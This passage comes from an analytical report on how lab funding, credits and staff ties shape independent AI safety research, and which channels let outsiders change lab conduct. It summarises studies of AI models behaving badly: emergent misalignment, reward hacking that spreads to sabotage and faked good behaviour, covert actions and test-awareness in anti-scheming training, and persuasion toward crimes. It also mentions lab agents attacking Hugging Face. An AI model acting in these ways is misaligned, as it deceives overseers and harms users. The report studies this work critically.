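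OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Critics pointed out that a company that can run the test as often as it likes could benefit without breaking that promise, by trying many small changes to a model and keeping the ones that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do the same, because Epoch was not allowed to share the problems with them. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

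Nothing in this case suggests that OpenAI's money led Epoch to report a false result, but the lack of disclosure made a true result harder for the public to interpret. Readers who saw the score in December would have trusted it less, or at least differently, if they had known that OpenAI owned most of the problems and had the answers. Epoch has since promised to tell the public and its contributors about funding and access from the start. Doing so in this case would have prevented most of the trouble, with almost no harm to the benchmark.

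### Economists at OpenAI

A company has more direct control over its own employees' research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated that the company had become more reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, such as evidence of the jobs that AI might replace. It reports that at least one other person left for the same reason. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

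According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was moving away from real research and towards acting as the company's propaganda arm. Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". Kwon said this did not mean avoiding those subjects.

All three articles rely on reporting by *Wired*, whose account of the departures came from four unnamed sources. None of the articles identifies a study that OpenAI suppressed or a published one that was wrong. But if the accusation is true, OpenAI's economic research could mislead readers even when every published figure is correct, because nobody outside the company would know what was missing. Research by the Anthropic Institute's economists carries the same risk, since Anthropic controls what they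 publish.

OpenAI has since started to support economists outside the company. It invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange until July 2026 and said it would judge them on rigour, feasibility and fit with the programme's priorities, among other things. Economists with secure university posts have less to fear from disappointing OpenAI than its employees do. But OpenAI still decides which questions to support, so the programme could tilt research towards some subjects without anyone altering a result.

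### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

Independent groups often turn to philanthropy to avoid relying on lab money, but more and more philanthropic money comes from the same companies. Most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood Research and Resolution, has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of its giving that year came from other donors.

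That mix may change quickly. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would provide nearly $40 billion for all causes, a modest addition to the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But even 1% of that new giving, nearly $400 million a year, would be transformative for AI safety, where a $160 million grant is exceptionally large.

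Smith says Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient, and he expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. He also argued that philanthropists can pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

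Stan concludes, more harshly, that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies it examines. Suppose a foundation that funds this scrutiny keeps half its wealth in AI shares and gives away a fixed percentage each year. If those shares fell by 60%, its budget would fall by 30%. The groups checking a struggling lab might then lose funding just when the lab was most tempted to cut corners on safety.

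This risk is greatest while donors still hold the shares. A donor who sells them and puts the money into ordinary investments no longer gains when the AI company does well. One critical report is also unlikely to reduce a foundation's wealth noticeably, so evaluators have little reason to soften a report to protect that wealth.

Donors' loyalties could matter more. Someone who spent years at Anthropic may sincerely want to fund safety research but also find it easier to believe criticism of OpenAI. Many such donors know more about the dangers than ordinary philanthropists do, which could make them better judges of research. But it would be unhealthy if groups that want to criticise a lab had to raise nearly all their money from its current and former employees. METR's rule against gifts from lab employees also becomes harder to apply when a foundation combines gifts from many people.

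### Credits instead of cash

Labs also support outside research with free use of their models. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing power and model credits, plus access to its models, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, but neither is giving cash. The chipmaker Nvidia also offered $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research that month.

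A gift of credits costs a lab less than its stated value, because labs price credits at what a customer would pay rather than what it costs to run the model. Researchers can spend the credits only on that lab's products, and after a few years of building their tools around Claude or GPT, they may find it expensive to switch. The lab can also decline to renew the gift.

The conflict of interest is fairly small for most of what the new lab plans to do. A researcher designing a vaccine with Claude has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. The conflict would be larger if the government asked the lab whether Claude or GPT could help someone make a biological weapon, since a damaging answer could upset a company that supplies much of the lab's equipment. Public money helps because it lets the lab pay its staff even if a company withdraws, and the lab will also be an independent nonprofit. The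 government has not yet named a director or said how long its £100 million has to last, so it is too early to judge how well the staff could do without the companies' help.

Free credits are harder for an evaluator to replace. Donors could occasionally cover the $400,000 worth of model use that the Hugging Face investigation needed, but a group that did a dozen such investigations a year would need nearly $5 million for computing alone.

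### Separating the payer from the work

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, shows that research can survive on industry money for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding for studies of air pollution. One committee of scientists chooses the studies and another reviews the results, and neither represents the funders. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Carmakers have a reason to keep contributing because the government pays half. If they left, the research might continue and nobody would have to listen to their concerns.

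The Alignment Project is the closest equivalent in AI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes it as a £27 million fund whose backers include governments, philanthropies and AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60 with the help of expert reviewers and a moderation board. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection.

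One of the grants went to LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, later urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. This is a small sign that the backers do not veto their critics. But the fund's independence has not faced a severe test, because most of the work it supports is in subjects such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, and is unlikely to embarrass a particular company. UK AISI also needs the labs' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

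The labs' AI Safety Fund is less independent of them, because their association, the Frontier Model Forum, manages the grants itself. The Forum plans to spend what remains of the $10 million fund on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles. That may be a sensible use of a small sum, but it gives an industry body more say over which questions count as urgent.

METR refuses payment, which avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, that auditors needed the next fee. But labs can still choose their evaluator, as the factories chose their auditors, so a lab that dislikes METR's findings can invite someone else. Apollo Research's fees, like the flat fee in Gujarat, do not depend on the result, but its clients also choose whether to hire it again.

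| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the researchers or auditors | What industry could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool that the researchers raised | Random assignment | Little, because factories had to accept the auditor |
| Health Effects Institute | US government and motor industry, about half each | A committee of scientists | Its half of the core budget |
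| Alignment Project | Governments, philanthropies and labs | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | Future contributions |
| AI Safety Fund | Labs and philanthropies | The labs' association | Future contributions and the grants themselves |
| METR's assessments | Donors; labs give free model use | METR and the lab agree to work together | Access, free model use and further invitations |

No AI programme yet combines the four changes that worked in Gujarat. A government could charge labs a levy, have a public body assign each lab a qualified assessor, and pay a second team to repeat some of the assessors' work. The experiment did not test a levy, since the researchers raised the money themselves, but under a compulsory charge labs would have no more choice of auditor than the factories had.

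AI assessments would have to be rechecked much more often than pollution readings were in Gujarat. A pollution auditor took many readings, so a 20% chance of a recheck on each one was a serious threat. An AI assessor might complete only three large assessments a year, and at the same rate would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of going the whole year without a recheck. Rechecking half of all assessments would cut that chance to about 13%, but would add one recheck for every two assessments in a field already short of experienced people.

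Labs would also object to letting an assessor they had not chosen see their most valuable secrets. If the law let them reject individual assessors, they could cite security to avoid the toughest ones. A government could reduce this problem by vetting assessors in advance and requiring labs to accept whichever of them it assigned.

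## Whether outside research changes what labs do

Even a fully independent finding makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it, and that usually means somebody at a lab. Labs do often adopt practices that outsiders have recommended. But a lab may have planned the change already, or made it because of an accident, a competitor or a new law. Before crediting outsiders with a change, it is reasonable to ask three questions:

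- Did the outside work come first?
- Did the lab cite the work or clearly use it?
- Would the lab have been unlikely to do the same thing anyway?

The hardest question is whether a lab would have made the same change without outside research, because labs rarely publish their plans. The research may only have sped up the change. If a lab would have added a safeguard a year later anyway, the research contributed a year of extra protection. The size of the change also matters, since writing a follow-up paper takes a lab much less work than changing how it trains its products.

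### Ideas taken up as policy

The best-documented case began in 2023, when ARC Evals, the team that became METR, proposed that each lab write a responsible scaling policy. The policy would state which dangerous abilities the lab could not yet handle safely and what it would do before building a model that had them.

Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed the commitments in its responsible scaling policy "in the spirit of" the framework that ARC Evals and its adviser Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals explained the idea publicly in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). ARC Evals also helped with Anthropic's tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model that passed half of the tasks would trigger stricter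 safeguards.

Anthropic would probably have published some kind of safety policy without ARC Evals. It also credited government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, and many of its safeguards for existing models repeated promises it had made to the White House that July. It is less likely that, without ARC Evals, the policy would have included a promise to stop training that depended on the results of particular tests.

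The idea spread quickly. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That August, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed policies that existed. There were twelve by December 2025, when METR published a new version (METR, 2025). The table roughly matches the five parts of the original proposal to the elements METR counted.

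| What ARC Evals proposed in 2023 | Closest elements in the December 2025 policies | Policies with the element, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections: safeguards needed at each stage | Security for model weights; safeguards on deployment | 11; 12 |
| Evaluation: tests that give early warning | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities; a timetable for testing | 7; 9 |
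| Response: readiness to pause | Conditions for halting development; conditions for halting deployment | 8; 9 |
| Accountability: ways to check compliance | Internal or external oversight | 12 |

METR recorded whether each policy contained an element but did not assess the element's quality. The companies were most likely to include oversight and deployment safeguards, and less likely to say when they would stop developing a model.

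#### What the policies changed

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy pressured them to.

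After the filters were invented, other teams had to build them into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies selling access to Claude applied the same rules. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some teams would have prioritized this work, leaving the models poorly protected. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

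Karnofsky has an interest in the success of an idea he helped develop, but he is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort. He also worries that the policy's focus on stopping the theft of model weights drew attention away from routine security. His account is unusually valuable because he saw the company's decisions and can say what he thinks would have happened otherwise.

OpenAI's thresholds have also had consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, which shows that a company can change its own rules just as they begin to matter.

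#### The promise Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying new models whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of its planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower the safeguards already in place.

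Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its quick biology tests no longer showed that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone. An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

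Outsiders had warned that the promise might be weaker than it looked. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes an early complaint from Oliver Habryka that people were confusing ARC Evals' ideal policy with the one Anthropic had written. ARC Evals itself expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and suggested an exception that would let a cautious lab continue if its rivals were racing ahead. But a lab using the exception would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too strong, and that evaluations were never likely to reveal a single clear line between safe and dangerous.

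The change upset some people who had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treated it as a question of trust and examined how far Anthropic had broken its word. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft, but the decision was Anthropic's. He told TIME that Anthropic seemed to believe it had to "shift into triage mode" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

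The same revision made Anthropic more open. It committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, getting an outside review. METR's reviews of those reports led Anthropic to correct several of its claims. Anthropic therefore extended the least burdensome part of the original idea and gave up the part that could have been most burdensome. Karnofsky defends roughly this approach, arguing that a policy should get as much safety as possible "per unit of business pain". Critics of voluntary commitments could accept that description and still think that the most important safeguards are the ones that hurt a lab's business.

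### Findings that labs follow up

A surprising experiment can influence a lab without a negotiated policy. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

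The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned in the same way, so the flawed code alone did not explain the effect. The apparent intention behind the code also seemed to matter.

In June, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which cited the earlier experiment. They produced the same effect with other kinds of bad training data and examined GPT-4o's internal activity, which the outside researchers could not do. They found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that strongly influenced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the misbehaviour.

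The outside work came first, and OpenAI acknowledged it. OpenAI already had the tools to study a model's internal activity, but outside researchers gave it a new question to apply them to. The visible result was a research paper rather than a product change.

Anthropic took a related idea further in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), which reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage research and fake good behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. The security class in the earlier experiment had worked in much the same way, by giving the model less reason to treat what it was learning as wrongdoing. Anthropic said it was using the technique, called inoculation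 prompting, to train Claude.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to an outside finding changing how a lab trains its products. Betley and colleagues share the credit with several other groups that developed inoculation prompting in between, including researchers in Anthropic's own fellowship programme.

#### A warning with mixed results

FAR.AI and its academic partners had less clear success with *It's the Thought that Counts* (first published in June 2025). Frontier models almost always refuse a direct request to help with a crime, but many would agree to persuade someone else to commit it. The researchers tested how often models tried to persuade people of claims ranging from harmless to extreme, and released their code so that labs could run the same test.

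In February 2026 the team tested newer models and reported, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026), that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never complied with requests to persuade on the most harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of these cases at its low reasoning setting, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 25% at its high setting. The results for Google's competitors showed that a lab could fix the problem, and Google had been able to use the test for months.

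Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) claims that after FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google later built its own manipulation evaluations and reduced Gemini's compliance by more than 50 percentage points. If true, this would be an important success for an outside group. But Founders Pledge was explaining why it had given FAR.AI $500,000, so it had a reason to emphasise the group's influence.

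There are other reasons for caution. Google had already published manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro before the February retest, so FAR.AI's warning about that model cannot have started this testing, although FAR.AI's 2025 results might have. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini's compliance rose and fell sharply from one release to the next, with no overall trend, so a large drop could be another of these swings. If the rate fell from 90% by just over 50 percentage points, it would still be nearly 40%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google DeepMind (2026) has since published research on manipulation, but that research does not cover topics such as terrorism and child safety, which the company says it tests separately.

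OpenAI's and Anthropic's improvements are hard to attribute to the research too. They came after the first test, but both companies were working on how their models handle many kinds of harmful requests, and Kowal and colleagues offer no evidence that either was responding to their results.

### Joint experiments

An outside group that works with a lab on an experiment can influence the research before the lab has settled on an answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information.

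OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to consider written principles against deception before acting. When researchers tested these versions in situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The trained models still misbehaved seriously in rare cases. They also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

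Apollo had studied scheming for two years and brought its tests to the project. OpenAI had already developed the training method, and only OpenAI could apply it to its models. OpenAI might have run a similar experiment alone, but it would have had to judge its own method with its own tests. The collaboration changed experimental versions of two models, but the results do not show that OpenAI trained later products differently because of Apollo's work.

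### Measurements that labs adopt

METR's most widely used measurement is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

To calculate it, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

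P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If β were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

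Labs have used these figures in their own publications. OpenAI included METR's assessment of GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, in the safety document it released with the model in August 2025. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the much shorter periods that people usually let Claude work alone.

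The time-horizon measurement came from outside the labs, and they credit METR for it. But labs already had their own tests of how well models worked alone, and quoting a number is a small change in behaviour. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a lab had delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a model's time horizon, though the figure may be too uncertain for such decisions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR has studied how much its results depend on modelling assumptions, and a company would be unwise to base a strict rule on a number that changes greatly with the method.

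### Fellowships and staff moves

People can bring ideas into a lab more effectively than papers can, because they are still there when the company has to put the ideas into practice. The clearest example is Karnofsky, who helped develop responsible scaling policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full time in January 2025. He then led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, after arguing for such a change for about a year.

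Karnofsky helped bring the idea to the labs, and after joining Anthropic he led the removal of the idea's best-known promise. His career shows that an outsider can gain real power over a lab's policy by joining it, but also that outsiders cannot count on a former colleague to defend their original proposal. Joining Anthropic may not have changed his mind, since he says he never wanted responsible labs to slow down alone while others raced ahead.

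Fellowships influence labs on a smaller scale. Fellows at Anthropic helped develop inoculation prompting, and some have published training methods that the company could use. But they are only partly outsiders, since Anthropic pays them and its staff supervise their projects. It is also hard to know what the same people would have achieved elsewhere, or whether the company's employees would have had the same ideas.

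### Public ratings

Ratings are meant to embarrass companies into improving, or to reward those that already have. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. Between the summer and winter editions of 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. These changes are small and do not show that the companies acted because of the index. In both editions, no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

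The evidence is better for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to answer 100 questions about their models. The average score was 58, up from 37 the previous October. On average, companies disclosed new information on nearly 17 of the questions. Because they gave this information directly to the researchers for the index, they probably would not all have published the same details at that time without being asked.

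After improving, the average score fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, although the researchers had also revised the questions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, gave Google zero on a question about which of its products supplied the most user data for training. Companies seem willing to answer some questions when researchers rate their transparency, but they can stop when the answers become commercially sensitive.

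*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a more detailed rating published in December 2025, assesses the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria and suggests improvements on each. Nobody can yet credit it with changing a policy, but its detail would make its influence easier to test later. If companies improved mainly where the assessors had made specific suggestions, that would be better evidence of influence than a general rise in scores.

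### Law and the planned standards body

Outside ideas can also reach labs through governments. ARC Evals hoped from the start that lawmakers would draw on the labs' voluntary policies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk. METR sets passages from both beside the matching parts of the companies' policies, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these rules.

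METR deserves only part of the credit for the laws, because many other people helped to shape them. But the laws make its influence harder to reverse. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, because California does not require one, but it could not simply stop publishing a framework, which the state does require.

The labs are now planning rules of their own. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed organisation is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

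Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then decided to create a standards body without the government, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, how labs report safety incidents, and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not said how the body would enforce these standards.

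This last point matters because FINRA can fine firms and expel them from the industry, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A body without such powers or government backing would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, which the same companies already run. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered at first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

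Independent researchers had already proposed much of what the new body would do. AVERI called for common auditing standards in January 2026, and METR proposed keeping systematic records of incidents in July. But the public plan came from the head of a lab, while the companies were under pressure from resignations, a serious security breach and the threat of regulation. The researchers probably influenced the body's planned tasks more than the decision to create it.

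### Accidents as a rival explanation

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 show how difficult it can be to separate the influence of research from that of events. On 18 August the company announced stronger monitoring, security and alignment work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin.

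METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack eight days after this announcement, so the published report cannot have prompted it. But OpenAI had received the first draft on 1 August and may have used it privately. The attack alone gave OpenAI enough reason to act, so outsiders cannot measure how much the researchers' work contributed.

It is also hard to tell whether outside research caused a later change. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing their most advanced reinforcement learning, and included guidelines on investigating misaligned behaviour. METR had recommended such investigations two months earlier. OpenAI may have learned from METR's proposal, from working with METR's investigators, or from having to explain a serious incident of its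 own.

Outsiders also need people inside a lab who will act on their advice. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Which channels have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the channels by the strength of the evidence that outsiders changed a lab's conduct, strongest first. It does not rank them by how much good they could do. For example, a law could have far more effect than a transparency rating, but it is harder to trace to particular researchers.

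| Channel | Traced case | Best evidence of influence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas taken up as policy | ARC Evals and responsible scaling policies | Anthropic credited ARC Evals, and an insider says the policy led to stronger safeguards | Governments were making similar proposals, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause |
| Findings that labs follow up | Emergent misalignment | OpenAI cited and extended the finding; Anthropic uses a related training technique | Others helped to develop the technique |
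| Public ratings | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies gave the researchers information they had not published before | Scores later fell |
| Joint experiments | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in two models | No public evidence that later products changed as a result |
| Law | California's duty to publish a safety framework | The law resembles policies that METR helped to inspire | Many other people shaped it |
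| Staff moves | Holden Karnofsky | He led the revision of Anthropic's policy | He did so as an employee, and the revision removed a commitment |
| Measurements | METR's time horizons | OpenAI and Anthropic quote the figures | No known decision depended on them |
| Standards body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its planned tasks resemble outsiders' proposals | A lab's chief executive proposed it, and it has not yet started work |

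The ranking favours cases that leave a public record. A conversation between an evaluator and a lab's safety team could prevent a disaster without the public hearing about it. Outside groups also have more reason to publicise their successes than their failures, and a lab may prefer to present a change as its own idea.

### Influence from labs to outsiders

Labs influence independent researchers at least as easily as researchers influence labs. Betley and colleagues could run their experiment on GPT-4o only because OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from the claims Anthropic chose to make. When a lab publishes a new training method or kind of safety document, outsiders often spend the next few months studying it.

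Some of this influence is deliberate and useful. The Anthropic Institute shares data and research questions, and funds four-month fellowships for people who want to work on those questions. They include how to run a "fire drill" for a sudden acceleration in AI research, and what happens to professions when AI does the work that used to train beginners. These are good questions that many academics may not have considered. But a young researcher who needs money and data has a strong reason to choose one of them over a question that Anthropic would prefer nobody studied.

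The planned standards body could give labs more direct influence, because it would certify auditors. According to 李, its organisers had considered Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, among others, as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. Advisers with that experience could help keep the standards high, but they would also be helping an organisation created by the labs decide who is qualified to check the labs' work.
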